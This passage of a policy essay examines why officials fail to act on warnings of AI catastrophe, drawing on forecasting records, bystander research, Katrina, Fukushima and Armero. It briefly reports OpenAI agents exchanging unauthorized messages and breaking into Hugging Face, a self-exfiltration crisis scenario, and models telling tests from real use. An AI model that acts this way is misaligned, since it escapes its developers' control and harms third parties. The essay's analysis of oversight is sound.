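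He was partly wrong to predict that people would never be able to talk about imminent AGI without fear of looking foolish, since senior staff at AI companies now discuss it openly. His claim that the signs would remain open to dispute has held up better. War on the Rocks points out that unauthorized messages between AI agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May 2026, but the company did not grasp their significance until a security alert in July, about two months later.

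### Forecasts of AI and what happened

If experts discount what they have never seen, their forecasts of AI should tend to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this with AI experts and with superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts from 2022. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) report two surveys of its current panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different group, 421 volunteers who mostly expected rapid progress and feared its results.

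| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | It did |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Best score in 2026 on a test of hard programming problems | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Longest software task, in human working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
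| Volunteers | Best score in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Volunteers | Best score in 2025 on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Volunteers | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Volunteers | Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

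Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated what AI could do, but some of their errors are smaller than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from the programming test that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on its article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The new model solved five, while the best earlier models had together solved three.

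The volunteers overestimated AI performance on one programming test, underestimated it in cybersecurity, and were almost exactly right about a hard mathematics test. They also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. People who worry about AI seem to have predicted the technology more accurately than how many others would worry about it.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate new technology. In 2022, superforecasters expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually removed, and experts expected 60 times as much. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. For a growing hazard, a trend is a better guide than the number of years without a disaster. But a trend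 in test scores doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, and in the same study the most accurate forecasters didn't share a particular view about long-term risks.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the midpoint for when that would happen if it did. The definition was demanding: the system had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Daniel Kokotajlo expects a narrower milestone much sooner. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had pushed his forecasts later during 2025, according to *A visualization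 of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*.

Experts' dates for AGI may partly reflect habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median in surveys of researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, but it also mentions an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the forecast is made. The researchers' date of 2047, given in 2023, was 24 years away, and so was the panel's date of 2050, given in 2026. If the date always stayed 24 years away, people relying on it would never conclude that it was time to act.

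### The bomb that governments believed in

Some people who warn about AI think that governments will act without a disaster. They argue that politicians could delay acting on most hazards because their own lives were not at stake, but an AI system that killed everyone would kill them too. Once politicians understood this, they would treat the threat as seriously as a possible war. Governments, after all, acted on the atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one.

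Before 2001, personal danger did prompt leaders to protect their own buildings somewhat better. A 1995 intelligence estimate named the White House and the Capitol as vulnerable, and a small plane had crashed on the White House lawn the year before. The Secret Service worked on airborne threats to Washington, but whether the country's air defences could stop a suicide hijacking never reached the national agenda.

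The atomic bomb is stronger evidence that governments can act without a precedent. They began work on it while leading physicists still disagreed about whether it was possible, which also counts against Yudkowsky's claim that people will not act on disputed signs. But Britain and the United States decided to build the bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get it first, which it never did. Leaders already knew how to respond to an enemy with a better weapon, a very old kind of threat, even though this particular weapon was new.

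Warnings that called for restraint had less success. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that found his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control before the first test, without result. After the bomb had destroyed two cities, several plans to hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international body received serious attention, which Hatz attributes to the bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of crisis that followed. Those who built the bomb had needed only an argument and a rival to begin, not a demonstration of this kind. The plans for international control still failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw the American plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

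A leader who comes to believe that AI is immensely powerful could therefore conclude that nobody should build it, or that his own country must build it first. The second conclusion is more familiar, and models of technology races suggest that it is especially dangerous when rivals are close. Unlike a bomb, which harms whoever its owner chooses, an AI system that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it. That should make stopping more attractive than it was in the 1940s, but only to a leader who believes that control could fail, and there is no precedent to support that belief because no country has ever lost a war to its own invention.

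## Why risks that cross many boundaries have no owner

Officials may believe a warning and still do nothing because each thinks acting on it is someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Government agencies may also each hold only part of the power needed to act.

### A seizure heard over an intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané put each student alone in a room to discuss college life over an intercom. The students then heard one participant, actually a recording, choke and call for help as if having a seizure. Some believed that nobody else was listening, and others believed that one or four other people were listening too. Unlike the students in the smoke-filled room, they couldn't see anyone else's reaction, so other people's false calm couldn't mislead them.

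| Listeners, including the student | Students who went for help before the seizure ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

If the other listeners had been real and had acted independently at the rates in the table, the victim's chances would have been about the same with two or five listeners as with one. The chance that at least one listener went for help before the seizure ended would have been 1 − 0.38² ≈ 86% with two listeners and 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84% with five.

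Later research broadly confirms that people help less when others are present. *The bystander-effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a small to moderate effect, which was weaker in dangerous emergencies. But *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in during 91% of them, and that this was more likely when more people were there. A street fight is plainly an emergency, though, and bystanders can see whether anyone else is helping. Agencies warned about a distant harm often can't tell how urgent it is or whether another agency is acting.

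### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) that selfish, rational parties can fail in the same way. Each of N parties decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. A party that acts loses c, but if at least one party acts, everyone gains b, which is larger than c. A party on its own would always act, but in a group each would rather someone else did.

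Suppose each party waits with probability q. A party that acts gets b − c. A party that waits gets b unless all N − 1 others also wait, so it can expect b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹). If the first amount were larger, everyone would act, and if the second were larger, nobody would. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all parties behave alike and none gains by changing, the two must be equal. This gives qᴺ⁻¹ = c/b, and the probability that all N parties wait is

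qᴺ = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The ratio c/b is the cost-loss threshold. If protection costs a quarter of the loss it would avoid, the results are:

| Parties | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

The last column keeps rising towards 25% as more parties join. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested this prediction with groups of 2 to 12 people. Each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteers. Diekmann's model therefore seems to describe individuals better than groups, which fits the footage of street conflicts.

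The game also has equilibria in which one particular party always acts and the rest rely on it. Naming an owner lets everyone know which party that is, so the risk that nobody acts disappears with no extra effort.

Giving a risk a single owner works only if that owner can do the whole job and has enough reason to. An agency pays for a precaution from its own budget, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If protection costs a quarter of the loss it would prevent, an agency that counts only a fifth of the benefit as its own will not act, even if no one else can.

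### New Orleans before Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans in August 2005 and killed well over a thousand people in the region. The Army Corps of Engineers had designed and built the levees and floodwalls, local levee boards maintained them, and the city's Sewerage and Water Board pumped rainwater into drainage canals. In *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* (2007), a panel of the American Society of Civil Engineers found that no single agency was in charge of hurricane protection. The builders had constructed the system in separate pieces, with strong sections next to weak ones, even though a single gap was enough to let water through.

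The drainage canals in New Orleans show the effect of divided responsibility. Woolley and Shabman (2008) recount in their *Decision-Making Chronology* that the Corps had favoured gates at the mouths of the canals to keep out storm surge. The levee board and the water board objected, partly because closed gates could interfere with pumping out rainwater. Congress sided with them, and the Corps built floodwalls along the canals instead. Some of those walls broke during Katrina.

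Each body had a sound reason for its position, and none was responsible for weighing the risk from rain against the risk from storm surge for the whole city. But the walls broke because the Corps had overestimated the strength of the soil beneath them, and a single agency could have made the same mistake.

Naming an owner didn't help evacuate the residents without cars, of whom there were perhaps 100,000. In April 2005 a new state emergency plan made Louisiana's transportation department responsible for moving people in an evacuation. According to the Senate inquiry's report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), the head of the department admitted that it had done nothing to prepare. The state did much better with people who could drive. After bad traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in 2004, it revised its plan for making highways one-way, and more than a million people left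 the region by road before Katrina.

These bodies had discussed the danger together. In July 2004 about 300 local, state and federal officials spent five days on an exercise called Hurricane Pam, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for. In its scenario, a slow storm flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. The officials worked mainly on what to do after the storm, such as rescue and shelter. They assumed that water would flow over the levees without breaking them, and they did not settle how to get people without cars out beforehand. Their plan was still a draft when Katrina arrived. Everyone who needed the warning received it through the exercise, but the exercise could not give any of them authority over the others.

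### The letter to the Queen

In November 2008, at the London School of Economics, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. The British Academy gathered economists, bankers and officials to discuss her question, and Tim Besley and Peter Hennessy sent her a letter on its behalf the following July. They wrote that most people had seemed to be doing their own jobs properly but had missed how their work added up to "interconnected imbalances over which no single authority had jurisdiction". One large bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but their job was to judge particular loans and investments, and the danger lay in the system as a whole.

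Everyone can check their own part and still miss a risk that crosses boundaries. In an invented example, ten banks each hold $10 billion in mortgage securities and insure them with the same insurer, which can pay out at most $15 billion. To its regulator, each bank appears to have covered its risk. But if the housing market falls everywhere at once, the insurer may owe $100 billion, and no one who looks at only one bank will notice that the insurer can't pay.

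The American insurer AIG came close to this. State regulators supervised its insurance companies, while the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, was responsible for the whole group, including the unit that had sold the protection. The government had to rescue AIG.

A missing owner was only part of the explanation. The letter also cited herding and wishful thinking as causes, and mentioned that some people had given warnings. Banks also had strong incentives to keep lending. But after the crisis, Parliament and Congress took the lack of an owner seriously enough to create bodies that watch the whole system, the Financial Policy Committee in Britain and the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States.

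### Who may act on a dangerous AI model

A dangerous AI model could cause harm through a cyberattack, a disease or a financial fraud, and each of these already belongs to a different agency. In late 2026, authority over the models themselves looks roughly like this:

| | Who may test | Who may stop a model | Who may investigate | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No federal agency has a general power to | Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department and state attorneys general | The developer, mostly under state law |
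| European Union | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission, which can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The AI Office | The developer, through fines and, for newer products, updated liability rules |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | No body has a dedicated power to | Police and existing regulators, each in its own field | The developer or user, under general law |
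| China | The Cyberspace Administration, for services offered to the public | The Cyberspace Administration, which can suspend a service | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | The provider |

The European Union has the clearest owner of AI risk, its AI Office. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

China's rules also name a regulator. Providers of certain public services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the assessments mainly concern content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped.

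Most of these powers apply to models on the market. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before that point, and the Chinese assessment covers services for the public. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time. California's SB 53 is a partial exception, because it requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

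Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. According to Zhang and colleagues, California requires a report within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's new law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice sets two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. One incident could trigger several of these deadlines, and they don't determine which government takes charge.

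### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff. The group is chartered to review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents and to recommend better responses "under existing authorities".

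The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027 to finish its work. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to build a system for companies to report incidents. The Force's leaders told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

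The Force could fix a weakness by giving companies one place to report, but it has no new power to stop a model. Its two aims, keeping the United States ahead in AI and protecting Americans, may also conflict. Clayton argues that they don't, because being first would help the country deal with the risks. Congress took a different view of nuclear power in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and separated the regulation of reactors from their promotion.

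Government testing of AI models is short of authority and money. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

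A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers would have to let the NSA examine a model before release, and would generally have to carry out its recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, but a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The sponsors introduced the bill on 10 November, so it has little time before this Congress ends.

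Diffusion of responsibility, where each party waits for another to act, doesn't explain all of this. The government considered licensing and rejected it in the June order, and Trump opposes tighter rules because he thinks a slowdown would help Chinese companies. In the warning chain, this is a failure to decide in favour of protection, which appointing another coordinator would not fix.

### Who is to blame when nobody meant harm

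Trump has argued that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His argument leaves out cases where an AI agent does something its developer never intended. ABC Color's *Veinticinco estados de EE.UU. instan al Congreso a regular la IA* (2026) reports that in September, 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, wrote to congressional leaders that what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have been a crime if a human had done it. But the main federal law against hacking requires intent. A prosecutor can't charge the agents, and would have trouble showing that OpenAI intended the break-in.

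A civil suit for negligence doesn't require proof of intent, but the victim would have to show what a reasonably careful developer would have done, in a field with few settled standards. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a defective design. This would give developers a reason to prevent harm even if no agency had foreseen it. Liability is poorly suited to the largest risks, though, because a company can't pay damages greater than what it owns, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

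The attorneys general asked Congress to require continuous safety measures and federal oversight. They also wanted to keep their states' own laws and be able to enforce the federal ones, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Comparing them to bystanders waiting for someone else to act would be unfair. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI and says that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", ITWeb reports. But such investigations usually begin after the harm has occurred.

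### Planning for an AI crisis

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto computers rented from a cloud company. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this case to ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. In the United States, the developer or the cloud company would probably notice first. The Force's reporting system might then pass the news on, if it was working. The quickest way to stop the model might be for the cloud company to close the account under its terms of service. That would leave the decision to a private firm with no duty to plan for it.

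National planners can miss such a case altogether. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or estimated to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this excludes the kind of new and uncertain danger that advanced AI could bring. They want governments to work out what they must be able to do across many scenarios, without first agreeing on which is most likely. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans didn't allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19.

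In a small pilot, they rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list. For some scenarios where people lost control of an AI system, they rated as many as 12 of the 13 indispensable. At most two team members rated each capability, so the figure is only illustrative. If it is even roughly right, divided responsibility would be a serious weakness. If each of 12 indispensable capabilities had a 90% chance of being ready, independently of the others, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them were ready.

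AI companies have plans too, and some say which test results would make them add safeguards or delay a release. But these plans mostly cover what one company would do by itself. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says that in a crisis, companies and governments would either discuss their responses for the first time or act without knowing how the others would decide. Each would have to use its own resources to prepare, while everyone would share the benefit, so each is likely to prepare too little.

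His remedy is a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and agencies state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. Those that failed to act as promised could lose a bond. The registry would remove the guesswork from the volunteer's dilemma, since each party could see whether anyone else planned to act, and it would make gaps hard to overlook. But the Hurricane Pam exercise brought the right people together to work through the right scenario, and it still left gaps that nobody had the authority to close. A registry would therefore need someone who could assign the missing tasks.

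### When several watchers are safer than one

A single owner can also fail, and then nobody else is watching. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that duplication in government is often worthwhile, because people can build a reliable system from unreliable parts. If one regulator catches 80% of dangerous models, two independent regulators of the same quality will catch 96% if either can stop a model, but only 64% if both have to agree.

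So overlap helps when any one organization can act alone. New Orleans had many organizations but little overlap of this kind, because the levee board couldn't make up for a floodwall that the Corps had designed badly.

Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards at nuclear sites may each become less careful because they rely on the others. Two regulators who relax in this way will still catch more dangerous models than one careful regulator if each catches more than about 55% of them. Five or ten regulators could each relax much further and still do as well as the careful one. For the same reason, a crowd at a street fight can be safe even though each person in it is less likely to step in.

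Regulators' reliance on the same information is a worse problem. If a developer's tests miss one danger in ten and every regulator relies on those tests, no number of regulators will catch more than 90% of dangers. American authorities depend heavily on what companies report, so adding more authorities may achieve less than enabling one to test models itself. Overlap also increases false alarms. If two regulators each mistakenly stop 5% of harmless models, independently of each other, together they will stop nearly 10%.

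The American states probably add some safety, because a state attorney general can open an investigation without waiting for the federal government. But the federal government may reduce this overlap in authority. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a new departmental task force has since absorbed it. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new task force may also require federal prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges, which could slow them down.

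Replacing the state laws with a federal one would make the country safer only if the federal regulator were able and willing to test and stop models. The attorneys general have asked for a better arrangement, in which a federal regulator sets rules that the states can enforce even if the regulator does not.

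## The cost of acting before harm is visible

An official who believes a warning and accepts responsibility for acting on it still has to decide whether protection is worth the cost. He has to pay now, and the harm may never come. Under the cost-loss rule, he should pay if the probability of harm times the loss L is greater than the cost C of protection, which means the probability must be above C/L. For a measure that costs $10 million and would avoid a loss of $1 billion, that threshold is 1%. An official who puts the chance of harm at 2% should therefore pay, even though the protection will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

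This assumes that the measure is sure to work. If it would prevent the loss only with probability e, the threshold rises to C/(eL).

| Chance that the measure works | Probability of harm above which it is worth $10 million |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% |

Someone can therefore fully accept a warning and still have good reason to oppose the remedy. A remedy with less than a 1% chance of working would not be worth $10 million even if the disaster were certain.

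### The value of waiting

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but an official can also wait and decide later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines this choice for wild land that someone wants to develop. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. If people may learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it for now has extra value because they will be able to use what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

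The argument supports whichever choice leaves the other open. If officials can still prevent the harm next year, they may do better to wait than to spend money they can't get back. If the harm is permanent and they could cancel the protection later, they should lean towards acting now. Often neither choice is fully reversible. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be permanent too, for instance when it requires equipment that can't be used for anything else.

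To put numbers on this, take the $10 million measure again and a 5% chance that the danger is real. Acting now costs $10 million, and never acting has an expected cost of $50 million. But if a study will settle the question within a year, the official can wait and buy protection only if the danger is real. As long as no harm can come during that year, waiting has an expected cost of only $500,000. If instead a real danger has a chance h of striking before the study is finished, the expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

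0.05 × [1,000h + 10(1 − h)] = 0.5 + 49.5h.

This passes $10 million when h reaches about 19%, so acting now is better than waiting for the study only if h is above that.

Waiting also has to bring information. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) stressed that Arrow and Fisher's result applies where people learn about the consequences of developing land whether or not they develop it. If they could learn only by developing some of it, leaving it all untouched would teach them nothing.

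### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

In 2008, almost three years before a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, staff at its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant was prepared for a wave of at most 5.7 metres. The staff based their calculation on a 2002 opinion from government earthquake experts, who had said that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, including off Fukushima, where no large tsunami was on record.

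According to TEPCO's own account of the accident, staff priced a seawall at "several tens of billions of yen" but doubted the calculation. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear manager, decided in July 2008 to consult the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. TEPCO commissioned the society's review in June 2009. In August 2010 it set up a working group on tsunami measures, because the person coordinating the issue feared that waiting for the review would cause more delay.

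*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reports that the regulator did not receive the 2008 results until 7 March 2011. According to The Hindu, one of the regulator's officials told TEPCO that "a speedy response was necessary" if the numbers were true, while the company planned to present a new assessment by October. Four days after the regulator received the results, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the plant. Eleven of the twelve emergency diesel generators in service failed, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

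A rough calculation suggests that the wall was worth building. A court later put TEPCO's losses at about 13 trillion yen. If the wall had cost 50 billion yen, it would have been worth building if it had more than about a 0.4% chance of preventing those losses. Acton and Hibbs cite evidence that large tsunamis had flooded the surrounding region about once every thousand years, which implies a chance of about 2% over twenty more years of operation. At that risk, the wall would have been worth its cost even with only a one-in-four chance of working. The wall might well have failed, since the earthquake that came was much stronger than the one in TEPCO's calculation.

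The company also had reasons to doubt the danger. A spokesman said the calculation had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. A manager who thought the estimate had only a one in ten chance of being right might have put the risk over twenty years at 0.2%. That is too low to justify the wall, so waiting for the engineers' review would have been defensible.

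But the same manager should have bought a cheaper precaution while he waited. If waterproofing the battery rooms had cost 1 billion yen and had only a one-in-five chance of preventing the disaster, it would have been worth doing at any risk of disaster above 0.04%. The cost and the chance of success are invented, but TEPCO later wrote that waterproofing or back-up power might have prevented the worst of the accident. In 2006 a trainee at its headquarters had worked out countermeasures for a tsunami higher than the plant was designed for, but the company never seriously evaluated them.

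TEPCO says its staff thought that only perfect protection would satisfy local communities and regulators, and that admitting the need for any measure would mean admitting the plant was unsafe. Slides from TEPCO (2012) list a fear that disclosing the tsunami studies would lead to an immediate shutdown. A watertight door is cheap, but by this reasoning installing one could reveal that the plant was unsafe and force it to close. The company therefore counted the cost of that disclosure against the door, although it has nothing to do with whether the door was worthwhile for the people living nearby.

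Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the executives were liable. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the official earthquake assessment scientifically reliable and ordered former executives to pay the 13 trillion yen in damages. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 because it found that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, in the presiding judge's view, the assessment did not give TEPCO enough reason to start construction quickly. The ruling concerns legal duty and doesn't settle whether the precautions were worth their cost, because evidence too weak to make someone liable for not waterproofing a room can still be strong enough to justify waterproofing it.

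### The evacuation nobody ordered at Armero

The Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz showed increasing activity for about a year before its eruption of 13 November 1985. According to Scientific American's *The Nevado del Ruiz Lahars*, scientists had drawn a hazard map, and the authorities knew that the town of Armero stood on deposits from an 1845 mudflow. Mark Horrell's *The tragedy of Armero* recounts that critics called the map "too alarming". The volcano erupted at about three in the afternoon, but the tremors soon returned to normal and the authorities decided not to evacuate. It erupted again at nine that evening. The heat melted part of the summit ice, and mudflows buried Armero. More than 23,000 people died in the disaster.

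The cost-loss rule also works with days of life in place of money. Suppose a night away from home is as bad as losing one day of life, and the average resident has 40 years, or about 14,600 days, left to live. Evacuating for a night is then worth it if the chance of a deadly mudflow that night is above 1 in 14,600, or about 0.007%. Organizations that monitored the volcano had urged evacuation two months earlier. Keeping the town empty for those two months would have been as bad for each resident as losing 60 days of life, so the chance of a deadly mudflow during that period would have had to be above about 0.4% to justify it.

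Officials could therefore argue in September that they should wait for a clearer sign. The afternoon eruption was such a sign, and they would have lost very little by acting on it. Waiting for another would have left little time, because the mudflows travelled down the volcano at about 30 kilometres an hour, according to EARTH Magazine's *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars*. Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, attributes the deaths to "misjudgment, indecision and bureaucratic shortsightedness" and believes Armero need not have had any victims.

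Planning in advance would have made the decision easier. After the disaster, Colombia drew up a plan for warning and evacuating the threatened areas. According to the National Academies' *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991), the government also distributed a simplified risk map widely in the towns at risk. Scientists had prepared the map before the eruption.

### The prevention paradox

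Nobody would have doubted an order to evacuate Armero to the hills that night after the eruption buried the town. But the same order, based on the same evidence, would have looked like a false alarm if the volcano had stayed quiet.

Successful precautions, like heeded warnings, may leave no evidence that they were needed, which is known as the prevention paradox. A wave leaves a waterline on the seawall that stops it, but a vaccination campaign that prevents an outbreak may leave no such trace. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and she takes a measure that is certain to prevent it. A year without harm would follow whether or not the danger was real, so she should still think the chance was 5%. Critics can't cite that year as proof that the measure was wasted, and supporters can't cite it as proof that the measure succeeded.

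Even an excellent policy for preventing an unlikely disaster will usually look wasteful. Suppose 100 towns each face a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss, and each spends $10 million on protection that works. Together they spend $1 billion and avoid an average of $2 billion in losses. But about 98 of the towns would have had no disaster even without the protection, and if there is no evidence of where it worked, nobody can tell which towns it saved.

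Researchers can sometimes recover the missing evidence by comparing protected places with unprotected ones. A worldwide pause in AI development would make this difficult, because it would leave no unpaused place for comparison.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The review doesn't recommend a particular policy.

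Evidence is already strong for some risks, such as AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security. For risks from future systems, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Waiting will help only if it brings better evidence, and it may not. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. If models recognize the tests, officials might learn little from a year of testing.

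Arrow and Fisher's argument applies most directly to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers can't recall the weights once they are published, but they can still publish them after a delay. Delay does have a downside, because open weights are especially useful to researchers and companies with few resources.

### What a pause would cost

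The cost of a pause depends on what is paused. Shutting down every AI service would affect almost a billion users, while pausing the training of more capable models would leave existing services running. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue of about $30 billion a year. If this annual rate would otherwise double steadily over the next year, and half the growth depended on new models, a one-year pause in training would cost them about $7.5 billion in revenue that year. With ten times the revenue, the loss would be $75 billion. Investors would also lose money on data centres built for training, though companies could use some of them to run existing models.

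The lost benefits could matter more than the lost revenue. AI is already useful in healthcare and scientific research, and better systems might save many lives. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent 1% of these deaths, a one-year pause would lead to 600,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. That is an enormous loss, but it is 0.0075% of the eight billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the pause would save more lives than it lost in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, the pause would have to lower that chance by more than about 1 in 1,300.

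### The case against acting early

Opponents of a pause have good reason to distrust this calculation. When the possible loss is nearly unlimited, the threshold is so low that the rule justifies almost any measure with a slight chance of helping. But a pause might also increase the danger, by giving less careful developers time to take the lead or by using up public patience before the most dangerous systems exist. If a pause is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, it has no expected benefit to offset its drawbacks. An opponent can therefore accept that AI may kill everyone and still reject the pause, because nobody knows which effect would be larger.

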